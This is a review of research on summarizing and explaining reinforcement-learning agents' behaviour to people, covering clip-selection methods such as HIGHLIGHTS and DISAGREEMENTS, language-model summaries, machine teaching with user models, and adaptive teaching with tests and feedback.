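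The main study used two agents that steered a car along a motorway. The better one crashed once every 700 time steps on average and the worse one once every 640. The worse one also failed in a few simple situations. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's driving, took the most critical 10%, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and showed people the most critical state from each group. Other participants saw ten random states or a minute of continuous driving.

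All 60 participants then rated how likely they would be to take over in various new situations. Those who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take over from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. These results are good evidence that choosing states by importance helps, since people who saw random states saw just as many. They are weaker evidence that users can work out what an agent has failed to learn. A situation may be missing from the ten pictures because it did not count as critical for the agent, or because another state in its group scored higher.

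Menkes and colleagues also tested whether summaries help people decide when to take over from a self-driving car. Their car drove well in three lanes of a motorway, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only slowed down. They scored each set of five recordings by how well a program that imitates the recordings could predict the agent's other actions. To search for the highest-scoring set, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates found so far. Among 160 people, those who watched a high-scoring summary were better at spotting when to take over than those who watched a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). Menkes and colleagues chose this score because people might interpret summaries in a similar way to the program, so their method relies partly on a user model.

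Huang and colleagues concede that people can notice a missing critical state only if they generalise correctly from the states they have seen. They suggest working out how people generalise, and showing them further states to correct their understanding. Importance alone may therefore not be enough to choose a good summary.

### Where two agents disagree

People often want to compare agents, for instance when they choose between two self-driving cars. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) explain why watching a separate summary of each agent can fail to show how they differ. Two good Pacman agents will probably both consider it important to escape when ghosts close in, and both will escape in the same way. Their summaries will look alike even if the agents play very differently the rest of the time. If the summaries show different situations, viewers can't tell what each agent would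 have done in the other's situations.

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states in which two agents choose different actions. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and in every state the algorithm checks what the other agent would do. When they disagree, the other agent plays alone for a few steps. The algorithm records where it ends up, returns it to the point of disagreement and lets the leader continue. The agents then swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up.

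Comparing two agents this way usually produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many don't affect the outcome. For example, two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by their outcomes. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, because agents may use different scales. The value of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values in that state. The importance of a disagreement is the difference in value between the states that the leader and the other agent reach after a few steps.

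Suppose the leader ends up in a state that the two agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other agent ends up in one that they value at 0.3 and 0.4. The totals are 1.7 and 0.7, so the importance is 1. Both agents value the leader's state more highly. But if each agent values its own state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2, both totals are 1.1 and the importance is 0. The ranking is therefore good at finding mistakes, but it may miss cases where the agents have different goals, such as a fast journey and a safe one.

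The two user studies fit this pattern. In the first, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. All three played reasonably well, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent struggled to pick the better one. One clip showed the best agent jumping back and forth between logs, which seems to have made it look indecisive. People who saw summaries of the agents' disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs of agents.

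In the second study, 45 people watched agents drive on a motorway with different priorities, such as speed or distance from other cars, and judged which agent had more of a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS summaries led to significantly better answers than HIGHLIGHTS summaries for only one of the two pairs of agents, mainly because HIGHLIGHTS happened to select only clips of one agent in the bottom lane, although that agent had no preference for that lane. People had no clear preference for either kind of summary. DISAGREEMENTS seems well suited to showing which agent is better, but its advantage in showing how agents differ is less certain.

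### Putting the behaviour into words

Clips leave the viewer to work out the general pattern in an agent's behaviour. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, consider this a basic flaw of summaries made from demonstrations and propose stating the pattern instead. Rules and decision trees can do this, but Admoni and colleagues write that they often fail when the agent must act on a lot of information or can observe only part of its environment. Rules must also refer to things that users understand. Users can understand "if a blue ghost is near, chase it", but not a rule about the brightness of particular pixels.

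Admoni and colleagues use a language model to write the summary. Their method, SySLLM, first turns the agent's experience into text. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, a program describes what the agent sees and does at each step, for example that it faces a locked door with a key to its left and then turns left. The prompt contains the descriptions of 50 episodes, an account of the task and instructions to describe the agent's policy concisely. If the descriptions are too long for the model, SySLLM divides them into parts, has the model summarise each part and then has it summarise those summaries.

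Language models produce a different text each time, so SySLLM generates several candidate summaries and selects one. Another model converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SySLLM averages these lists, ranks the candidates by their distance from the average and picks one from the middle of the ranking. In an earlier version, this was the fifth closest of ten (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025, *SySLLM*). The candidates closest to the average tend to be general, while those further away contain more specific details.

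The summaries read as if a knowledgeable observer might have written them. In one MiniGrid task, an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. According to SySLLM, an agent that saw only a small area around itself followed the wall on its right and reacted only to nearby objects. The summary of an agent that acted at random called its behaviour unstructured and noted that it picked up keys and dropped them without using them. This is reassuring, since a language model might easily have invented a strategy for an agent that had none.

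To check the summaries more systematically, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of each agent's behaviour and write their own summaries. Annotators then split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, counting partial matches as half. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' claims, and the experts supported 84% of SySLLM's. Across agents, coverage ranged from 69% to 93% and support from 77% to 93%. All the experts rejected a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls in its path and on adjacent tiles.

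Admoni and colleagues also compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in a study of 192 people, using three agents that performed the key-and-door task. Participants watched a two-minute video of an agent and rated both kinds of summary. The written summaries scored higher on all eight questions, and 75.5% of participants preferred them. In a second task, participants saw one kind of summary and tried to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the written summary were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

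People liked the written summaries much more but didn't recognise the agents any better. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, because the agents behaved very differently and one acted randomly. Or the text may have made people feel they understood the agent without giving them more usable information than the clips did.

### When fluent text is unfaithful

SySLLM can only infer an agent's reasons from its behaviour. The language model receives a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, but has no access to its Q-values or network. If a summary says that an agent opens the red door before the blue one to earn more reward, that reason is a guess that fits the record, and an agent with a different reason could have produced the same record. The same limit applies to the summary that one participant said explained why the agent seemed to turn at random corners.

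Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation may give users "a false sense of understanding" if it does not reflect what drives the agent's decisions. Admoni adds that a summary's faithfulness becomes harder to check as the text becomes more abstract and fluent. A written summary may describe something that never happened, whereas a HIGHLIGHTS clip shows what the agent really did, even if viewers misinterpret it.

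The comparison with experts only partly addresses this. The experts also had to infer the agent's strategy from its behaviour, so a natural but mistaken assumption shared by the experts and the language model would count as a match. Admoni and colleagues also cite performance figures. For example, they use an agent's 93% success rate and short episodes to support the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door. However, an agent could succeed just as often with a different strategy.

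A better test would count how often the agent turns towards the nearest key when another one is also in view. Developers could treat each sentence of a summary as a hypothesis, as Atrey and colleagues recommend for saliency maps, and check claims about behaviour against new recordings. To check claims about the agent's reasons, they would need experiments that change the environment, or access to the values the agent uses to choose. Somebody has to check both kinds of claim before users read the summary.

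## The case for designing summaries around how users infer

A summary can give the user the wrong idea of the agent even if every clip and sentence in it is accurate. It covers only a handful of situations, so the user has to infer what the agent would do in all the others. People who infer in different ways may reach different conclusions from the same examples, and if they do, choosing the best examples requires an assumption about how the user reasons.

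Methods such as HIGHLIGHTS measure how much depends on the agent's choice in a state, not how much a viewer can learn from seeing it. For example, a lot is at stake when a car brakes to avoid a collision. But a cautious car and an aggressive one would both brake, so a clip of the braking won't help a passenger tell which kind of car it is.

### What two demonstrations teach about a delivery robot

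*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses the example of a robot that delivers packages across a grid. Its reward falls by 1 for each action and by another 3 for each mud square it crosses, so its reward weights are −1 and −3. (The robot also gains 3.5 at a recharging station, but the example works without it.) The user knows that mud and actions may affect the robot's reward, but not by how much.

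In the first demonstration, a mud square lies between the robot and its destination. Driving through the mud takes two actions and going round it takes four. The robot goes round, which costs 4 instead of 5 (2 for the actions plus 3 for the mud). Because it accepts two extra actions to avoid the mud, the user can infer that mud costs at least two actions. The second demonstration uses a different map, with several walls, where going round takes six actions. The robot drives through the mud, which costs 5 instead of 6. Because it does not accept four extra actions to avoid the mud, the user can infer that mud costs at most four actions.

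The user must now predict what the robot will do on a third map, which is the same as the first except for one long wall. The wall makes the way round take eight actions, six more than the way through. A user who reasons as in the IRL model knows that crossing mud is as bad as taking between two and four extra actions, so they predict that the robot will drive through rather than take six extra actions to avoid it. An imitator, who predicts by resemblance, predicts that the robot will go round again because the map looks almost identical to the first. The robot drives through, for a total penalty of 5 instead of 8. The imitator's prediction has a regret of 3, which is the reward lost by taking the predicted route instead of the best one.

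An imitator who compared maps by the length of the detour would still predict correctly, because the third map would be more like the second.

If there were room for one more demonstration, showing the robot on the third map would teach the IRL reasoner nothing. It would show that the penalty for mud is equivalent to at most six actions, and the reasoner has already inferred that it is at most four. For the imitator, it might be the most useful clip available, because it shows what to expect on every map with a similar wall.

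### Choosing examples for a given learner

Ideally, a program would show users a summary, ask them what they now think the agent's policy is, add an example that corrects their worst mistake, and repeat. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues point out in *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies* that it is hard to query people at every step. They replace the person with a user model, which the program can query as often as necessary.

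In their 2019 paper, Lage and colleagues write the problem as

max_T ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) subject to |T| = k.

The summary T is a set of k states, each paired with the action the agent takes in it, and k is small because users have limited time. M is the user model, π* is the agent's real policy, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that M reconstructs from the summary. The program searches for the summary that maximises ρ, the similarity between the reconstructed policy and the real one.

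This is machine teaching, which means choosing the examples that best lead a given learner to a known target, here the agent's policy. Ordinary machine learning works in the opposite direction, with a program receiving examples and having to find the rule behind them.

The measure of similarity matters as well as the user model. One option is the share of unseen states in which M correctly predicts the agent's action. Another is how much reward the reconstructed policy would earn compared with the real one. If the robot goes round the mud on the left and M predicts that it will go round on the right, which is just as short, the first measure counts an error but the second doesn't.

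Trying every possible summary would take too much computation. With 1,000 clips to choose from, there are about 8 trillion sets of five, and the program would have to simulate what the user infers from each. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, which differ between the IRL and IL models.

### Users who infer rewards

For the IRL model, Lage and colleagues use SCOT, an algorithm that Brown and Niekum developed to teach computer learners (*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). SCOT assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features. For the delivery robot, the features are mud squares and actions, and the weights w are (−3, −1).

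The algorithm first calculates the feature expectations for each action in each state. These are the discounted amounts of each feature that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

μ(s,a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

where φ(sₜ) lists the features at step t and γ is the discount rate. Multiplying these amounts by the weights and adding them up gives the Q-value. So if the robot chooses action a when it could have chosen b, the user can infer that

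w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

In the first demonstration, the agent goes round the mud. Without discounting, this route crosses 0 mud squares and takes 4 actions, while driving through crosses 1 mud square and takes 2 actions. The difference is (0, 4) − (1, 2) = (−1, 2), so −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0, which means the weight for mud must be at or below twice the weight for an action. In the second demonstration, the agent drives through, and the difference is (1, 2) − (0, 6) = (1, −4), so the weight for mud must be at or above four times the weight for an action.

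Every possible pair of weights can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each inequality rules out all the points on one side of a straight line through the origin, so researchers call it a half-space constraint. Together, the two demonstrations leave a wedge of points for which the penalty for mud is between two and four times the penalty for an action. Watching the robot can't narrow this down to a single point, because weights of −6 and −2 produce exactly the same behaviour as −3 and −1.

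The wedge is the behavioural equivalence class of the two demonstrations, the set of reward weights under which both would be optimal. A policy also has such a class, the set of weights under which the agent's choices in every state would be optimal. A user who infers any weights in the policy's class can predict the agent's behaviour perfectly, except when actions tie or in the useless case where every state has the same reward. SCOT therefore searches for demonstrations whose class is no larger than the policy's.

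Two demonstrations are enough if every map has a single mud square, because a detour on a grid always adds an even number of actions. With more mud squares, they may not be. Suppose three lie in a row and going round them takes eight extra actions. The robot goes round, since the penalty for crossing is 9. A user who thinks the penalty is 2.5 per square, which fits both demonstrations, would expect a total of 7.5 and predict that the robot drives through. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes this as a general difficulty with IRL: rewards that explain the same behaviour can imply different behaviour in a new environment.

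Once it has the policy's constraints, SCOT drops those that follow from others. For example, if one constraint says the penalty for mud is at most that of four actions, another that says at most six is redundant. SCOT then simulates the agent from each possible starting state and works out which constraints each demonstration establishes. Finally, it repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most uncovered constraints, until all are covered.

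The starting state can greatly affect how much a demonstration reveals. Brown and Niekum give the example of a small grid with white cells and one grey cell, which is costly enough for the agent to avoid it. One demonstration of the agent's policy leaves open the possibility that grey and white cells cost the same. Another, starting from a corner where the agent has to go out of its way to avoid the grey cell, establishes everything there is to know.

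Picking greedily doesn't always produce the smallest set, but Brown and Niekum prove an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e, which means that the chosen demonstrations cover at least 63% as many constraints as the best possible set of the same size. They also compared SCOT with an earlier method, which adds demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of the remaining weights. On random grids with eight features, SCOT took about one second and chose 17 state–action pairs on average. A computer learner given these pairs got 0.7% of the agent's actions wrong. The most accurate version of the earlier method took nearly three hours and stopped after about eight pairs, from which the learner got 19% of actions wrong.

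A summary for people has a fixed length, so Lage and colleagues stop SCOT when it reaches the limit. If SCOT finishes early, they fill the remaining places with random demonstrations. A user who matched the user model would learn nothing from these extra demonstrations, although a real person might well learn from them.

### Users who go by resemblance

Lage and colleagues base their IL model on a theory from psychology, according to which people classify a new object by its similarity to objects they remember. They represent all the agent's states as points in a graph and connect them with links, which are stronger the more similar the states are. The states in the summary carry the agent's actions as labels, and the labels spread through the graph. For two possible actions, coded as 0 and 1, the prediction for an unseen state s is a weighted average of the values of the other states:

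π̂(s) = Σ v(s,s′) π̂(s′) / Σ v(s,s′),

where v(s,s′) is the similarity between s and s′. The model predicts action 1 if the average exceeds 0.5.

On the delivery robot's maps, 1 stands for going round the mud and 0 for driving through it. If the third map has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.3 to the second, the similarity-weighted average is 0.8 / 1.1 = 0.73, so the model predicts the robot will go round. In a larger graph, unseen states also influence each other, and a label can spread along a chain of states that each look like the next.

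To build a summary, the program tries adding each remaining state with its true action, updates all the predictions and counts how many would still be wrong. It keeps the state that leaves the fewest errors, then repeats. If ten maps have the same long wall as the third one, showing the robot on one of them may correct the predictions for the rest, whereas a demonstration that shows the penalty for mud more precisely may not correct any.

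The IL model depends heavily on which features determine similarity. In a grid world where each tile's colour determines its reward, Lage and colleagues gave the IL model the colours of the neighbouring tiles as well as the colour of the agent's own tile. Without the neighbouring colours, the model could not have connected the agent's direction with what lay in that direction. The IRL model needed only the colour of the agent's own tile, because it could plan a route to the valuable colours.

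### Observers who make mistakes

The wedge of possible weights assumes a user who can tell whether a route is the best possible one. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, doubted that people can do this. They wanted passengers to be able to anticipate how a self-driving car would behave in new traffic situations, depending on whether it put more weight on safety or on speed. Their simulated observer begins with many hypotheses about the car's reward weights, all equally likely, and updates them with Bayes' rule:

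P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ).

θ is a hypothesis about the weights, ξ₁ to ξₙ are the routes shown, and P(ξ | θ) is how plausible the observer would find a route if the hypothesis were true. The program adds whichever demonstration most increases the observer's belief in the true weights, up to a maximum of ten.

For an exact observer, P(ξ | θ) is 1 if the route ξ is optimal under the hypothesis θ and 0 if it isn't. This observer needed only one demonstration to learn the car's weights, because the program found a traffic situation in which the optimal route under every other hypothesis was at least slightly different. A passenger is unlikely to learn that much from one clip.

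Huang and colleagues therefore tried approximate observers, who compare the route shown with the best route under each hypothesis. A deterministic observer rules out a hypothesis only if the two routes differ by more than a threshold distance τ. A probabilistic observer multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by e^(−λd), where d is the distance between the routes and λ sets how strongly the observer reacts to it, so no hypothesis is ever ruled out completely.

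Take three hypotheses about the delivery robot: that mud costs 1, 3 or 5 when an action costs 1. If mud cost 1, the best route in the first demonstration would have been straight through, at a cost of 3. The robot's route cost 4, so the distance, measured in reward, is 1. If mud cost 5, the best route in the second demonstration would have been the long way round, at a cost of 6. The robot's route would have cost 7, so the distance is again 1. After both demonstrations, the observers hold these beliefs:

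| Cost of mud | Distance in first demonstration | Distance in second demonstration | Exact | Deterministic (τ = 1.5) | Probabilistic (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 33% | 21% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 21% |

The exact observer has found the right answer, while the deterministic observer has learned nothing because both mistakes were too small for it to notice. The deterministic observer needs clearer cases, such as the robot taking eight extra actions to avoid three mud squares. If the penalty for each mud square were 1, this detour would be worse by 5 than crossing the mud, so the deterministic observer would drop that hypothesis.

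Besides the difference in reward, Huang and colleagues used two other distances between routes. The Euclidean distance is the average gap between the positions on the two routes at each moment. The strategy distance is zero if both routes follow the same general strategy and infinite otherwise. Suppose the robot passes the mud on the left when passing it on the right would be just as short. The reward distance between these routes is zero, and so is the strategy distance if we treat going round the mud as one strategy. But the Euclidean distance is large because the routes are on opposite sides of the mud, so an observer who uses it might reject a correct hypothesis just because it led them to expect the robot on the other side.

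The two kinds of updating and three distances give five approximate observers rather than six, because a strategy distance of zero or infinity has the same effect under both kinds of updating. The probabilistic observer with reward distance is equivalent to maximum entropy IRL, which Lage and colleagues use to simulate IRL reasoners. That method normally allows for mistakes by the demonstrator, but the calculation is the same if the observer makes the mistakes instead.

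In a user study, demonstrations chosen for the best of these observers worked significantly better than those chosen for the exact observer, although most of the others did not clearly help. Huang and colleagues set τ and λ by trying powers of ten, not from data about people. Among the values at which the observer learned a reasonable amount, they kept the one that called for the most demonstrations, reasoning that people should benefit from several.

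### What users expect to see

How much a user learns from a demonstration also depends on what they compare it with. Suppose a user sees the robot drive through mud when the way round takes six extra actions. Most people would probably compare this with the whole detour and conclude that the penalty for mud is at most that of six actions. SCOT changes only one action at a time, so it compares the demonstration with a path where the robot turns aside once and then follows its usual policy. That policy takes the robot straight back and through the mud, because the total penalty from there is 6, compared with 7 for continuing round. This comparison shows only that actions carry some penalty, so SCOT would underrate the demonstration.

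Lee and colleagues criticise standard IRL for this reason. They add that it can overrate a demonstration by counting alternatives that no person would consider, such as a route that avoids one patch of mud only to drive through another. Their method samples reward weights that the user might currently believe in, works out which route a user with those weights would expect on each map, and picks the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining beliefs. After the first delivery demonstration, a user may think that mud is very costly and expect the robot to take four extra actions to avoid it. Showing the robot drive through the mud is informative because it contradicts this expectation.

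Researchers are still developing this approach. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) use each learner's test answers to update their model of what that learner believes. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also proposes choosing demonstrations based on what the user currently believes about the reward.

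Users may learn more if they know somebody chose the demonstrations for them. After the first demonstration alone, mud might be as bad as two extra actions or two hundred. But a user who knows the teacher wanted to be informative may reason that, if mud were as bad as two hundred, the teacher would have picked a map with a much longer detour. Brown and Niekum built a computer learner that reasons this way. It favours rewards that would have made the demonstrations a good choice for teaching, and in a simulated ball-sorting task it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard learner. The same reasoning would mislead someone who believed that random clips had been chosen to teach them, so designers should probably tell users how they selected the clips.

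### Explaining one plan to someone with a different model

Even the explanation of a single plan can depend on what the user believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, study robots that plan with an explicit model, which lists the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of each action. A plan that is optimal in the robot's model may look wasteful or pointless to a user whose own model of the task is different. In this approach, an explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that make the plan optimal there too.

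Suppose two people ask why the delivery robot took a detour. One hasn't noticed the mud and only needs to hear that it is there. The other sees the mud but thinks it is harmless, and needs to hear that the penalty for crossing it is greater than the penalty for two actions. A third person who knows both facts needs no explanation. Miller's research on why-questions explains this well, because the foil, which is what a person expected instead, comes from that person's own model.

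Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. To carry a block elsewhere, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about these requirements will wonder why it tucks in its arm. The shortest sufficient explanation is that Fetch can't move otherwise.

This explanation can stop working when the user learns more. If the user later finds out that Fetch must also lower its torso to move, the plan will seem to lack a step, because the user doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which remains sufficient whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, this explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it.

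The program finds the shortest explanation by starting from the user's model and trying corrections until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. In a block-stacking task where the two models differed in ten places, two or three corrections were enough. This supports the idea that an explainer who knows what the user believes can leave most things out. However, explanations of the same length may not be equally good. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some corrections more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

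The program needs the user's model as an input. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that this model is available and that the user can plan as well as the robot. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes an alternative that requires less from the designer. Users ask contrastive questions, such as why the robot didn't take another route, and each question adds a constraint to the planning problem. The system can then show what would happen under that constraint without first establishing what the user believes.

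There is also a risk of manipulation. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's real model, but note that without this rule their method could produce explanations that contradict it. Summaries carry a similar risk even when every clip is real, because a company that can predict what passengers will infer from a set of clips could choose the ones that make its car look safest.

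### What the user models take for granted

Methods based on IRL assume that users already know which features matter. Huang and colleagues state this assumption, and Lee and colleagues told their participants what the features were. But someone who watches the delivery robot avoid a mud square might think that it prefers the left side of the map or avoids anything brown. Such a user could reason perfectly and still get the wrong answer. The problem is worse when the features are unfamiliar. In their slides, Lage and colleagues write Pacman's reward in terms of pellets and ghosts, but they write only question marks for an agent that prescribes HIV drugs based on six biomarkers. The IL model has the same problem, because it also requires knowing which features make two states similar.

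Brown and Niekum argue that describing what an agent pursues as a weighted sum of features isn't a real restriction, because a feature can be any function of the state, however complicated. This is true for a computer learner, but using that flexibility makes the method's assumption about users less plausible. If a second mud square carries a larger penalty than the first because the robot's wheels are already clogged, the designer has to add a feature such as "mud crossed with clogged wheels", and the method then assumes that users will think of this feature too.

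A more serious problem is that SCOT and Huang's observers treat the agent's behaviour as optimal, while trained agents make mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot has learned its task imperfectly and sometimes drives through mud when the way round takes only two extra actions. An exact observer would conclude that mud is no worse than two extra actions. If other demonstrations show that it is worse than that, no hypothesis fits them all. A probabilistic observer would cope better, but would still treat the mistake as evidence of the robot's objective. Developers and passengers often want a summary to find out where the agent fails. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that human demonstrations are also noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the chosen features inevitably miss things the demonstrator cared about. The IL model is less vulnerable to this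 problem because it copies mistakes without having to explain them.

The calculations also become difficult for large problems. SCOT needs the agent's optimal policy and the feature expectations for its actions in every state. Brown and Niekum left continuous states to future work, suggesting a representative sample of starting states. Lage and colleagues had to group the states of the HIV simulator into 100 clusters before they could apply IRL. Their IL model compares every state with every other, which was possible for a Pacman board with one pill and one ghost, but a board with 30 pills can have trillions of states, too many to compare. Model reconciliation slows down as the user's model gets further from the robot's. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. Faster computers and approximations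 may help with these calculations, but users can take in only a few dimensions of a state at once. A summary that is informative in theory may therefore be impossible to show clearly.

The designer has to pick a user model without knowing how a particular user reasons. Lage and colleagues found both IRL reasoners and imitators, whereas Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, classed 15 of 25 participants as mainly IRL reasoners and only 2 as imitators. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that IRL alone does not fully capture how people generalise. They suggest that people may first decide which general strategy a car will follow, such as merging in front of another car or behind it, and only then imagine the details. A summary designed for the wrong kind of reasoner could be worse than one chosen without any user model. But users still draw conclusions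 about situations they haven't seen, and a designer who leaves out the user model has not tried to predict them.

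## The case for adapting to each user through tests and questions

A designer who doesn't know how a user reasons can test them. Suppose a user has seen the delivery robot take two extra actions to avoid mud, and then drive through mud when going round would have taken four extra actions. The designer asks the user to predict what the robot will do on a third map, where going round takes six extra actions. If the user predicts that the robot will go round, the demonstrations haven't worked for them, and the designer can show another. A summary prepared in advance would leave the mistake uncorrected.

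Researchers who favour adapting to each user argue that no user model chosen beforehand is good enough, because people start from different beliefs and misread examples in different ways. Lage and colleagues also found that people reconstruct a policy differently in different contexts, so a user who reasons one way about one agent may reason differently about the next. The explainer should therefore keep testing the user, or let the user ask questions.

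### Contradicting what the learner expects

In 2022, Lee and colleagues moved towards this by choosing demonstrations that contradict the learner's expectations, a method they call counterfactual scaffolding. The program stops when no further demonstration would narrow the learner's possible beliefs. But it chooses each one as if the learner had understood everything so far, without checking what they actually believe.

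They compared this method with their earlier one, which considers only routes that differ from the robot's by one action. They also tried introducing features gradually, for example by first showing how the robot trades off mud against actions, then recharging against actions, and only then all three together. In total, 216 people each learned about three simulated agents from five to seven demonstrations per agent. They then predicted each agent's route in six new situations, two of them easy, two medium and two hard. Lee and colleagues rated a test as hard if few of the beliefs a learner might still hold would lead to the right answer. The four groups had these shares of correct predictions:

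| How the program chose demonstrations | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| Learner's expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| One-action differences | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| One-action differences | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |

Counterfactual scaffolding raised performance on hard tests from 37% to 44% and lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%, with no significant effect overall. Participants also reported more mental effort. In the table, the drop on easy tests appears to come from one group, whose demonstrations contradicted their expectations about several features from the start.

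In 2024, Lee and colleagues described this result as better understanding of concepts shown late and worse understanding of those shown early, perhaps because the teaching had moved on too quickly. This is only one possible reading, because the 2022 study sorted its tests by difficulty, not by when people had learned each concept. Either way, a teacher who tested people along the way could have noticed that they were struggling with easy cases.

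### Keeping track of a learner's beliefs

Closed-loop teaching, the method that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds such tests. It represents what the learner might believe with a particle filter. Each particle is one set of reward weights that the learner may think the robot has, together with a probability. As in the 2022 method, the program compares a demonstration with the routes a learner might have expected and derives constraints on the weights. For each constraint, it multiplies every particle's probability by a factor proportional to

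1 if μ · x ≥ 0, or e^(κ μ · x) if μ · x < 0.

Here x is the particle and μ is the direction pointing into the side of the constraint that fits the demonstration, both scaled to length 1. κ sets how strongly the program reacts. Particles on the fitting side all get the same factor, while those on the other side get a factor that shrinks with their distance from the boundary. The update never rules out a belief, so the program can return to it if the learner turns out to have misunderstood.

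A wrong test answer also produces a constraint. The program compares the learner's route with the correct one and favours the weights under which the learner's route would have been better. Suppose there are only four particles, according to which crossing mud is as bad as 1, 3, 5 or 8 actions. The right answer is 3. If κ is 10, the probabilities change like this:

| Mud is as bad as | At the start | After first demonstration | After second demonstration | After wrong answer |
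|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action | 25% | 1% | 2% | <1% |
| 3 actions | 25% | 33% | 51% | 22% |
| 5 actions | 25% | 33% | 32% | 47% |
| 8 actions | 25% | 33% | 15% | 31% |

After the two demonstrations, the program assigns the highest probability to the learner having the right idea of the mud penalty. The learner then predicts that the robot will take six extra actions to avoid the mud on the third map. This would make sense only if mud were at least as bad as six actions, so the program now calculates that the learner probably overestimates the penalty.

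After many updates, a few particles may hold nearly all the probability, leaving the others of little use. The program measures this with the effective sample size, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of particle i. In the example, it starts at 4 and falls to 2.7 after the wrong answer. When it falls below a threshold, the program resamples, drawing a new set of particles from the old one and picking the more probable ones more often. If new evidence conflicts so strongly with the current particles that almost no probability is left, the program resets the filter. Huang and colleagues' simulated observers, by contrast, keep the same list of hypotheses throughout.

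The program teaches in short lessons, each on a few related constraints, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for mud. After the demonstrations, it gives tests on maps that look different from those in the demonstrations and contain distracting details. A learner who gets one wrong sees the correct route, then a remedial demonstration on a simple map and a remedial test. If they fail that too, they get more tests with corrections, but no more demonstrations, until they answer correctly. The program chooses remedial examples that address the learner's mistake, which may differ from the lesson's topic. On the third map, for instance, the learner has missed that mud is at most as bad as six actions, although the lesson had taught the stricter limit of four.

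### Does the testing help?

Lee and colleagues tested this with 206 people recruited online. After they excluded two, each of the three groups had 68 people. The open group saw only demonstrations that the program had chosen in advance, using the 2022 method. The partial group also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer if they got it wrong. The full group also got remedial demonstrations and tests. Everyone learned about two agents, the delivery robot and one that could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. In every group, the median total of demonstrations and tests was 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard agent.

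Participants then predicted each agent's route in six new situations. Average regret was 0.42 in the open group, 0.29 in the partial group and 0.24 in the full group. The full group's regret was 43% lower than in the open group, which had only preselected demonstrations (p = 0.027). The partial group did not differ significantly from either other group. Most of the full group's advantage came from the harder skateboard agent, for which regret was 0.33 in the full group and 0.62 in the open group.

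People in the full group didn't feel they understood the agents any better, and they didn't rate their focused attention or the helpfulness of each interaction any higher. With the skateboard agent, the partial group rated the teaching as less usable than the open group did (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5). Several people in the partial group wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suspect that people get frustrated when they learn they have misunderstood something and then get no further help.

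This is good evidence that a course with tests and corrections can teach more than one without them, even if it isn't longer. It is weaker evidence for the particle filter, because people often learn from practice with feedback that isn't adapted to them. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving another group the same kinds of tests and remedial examples in a fixed order.

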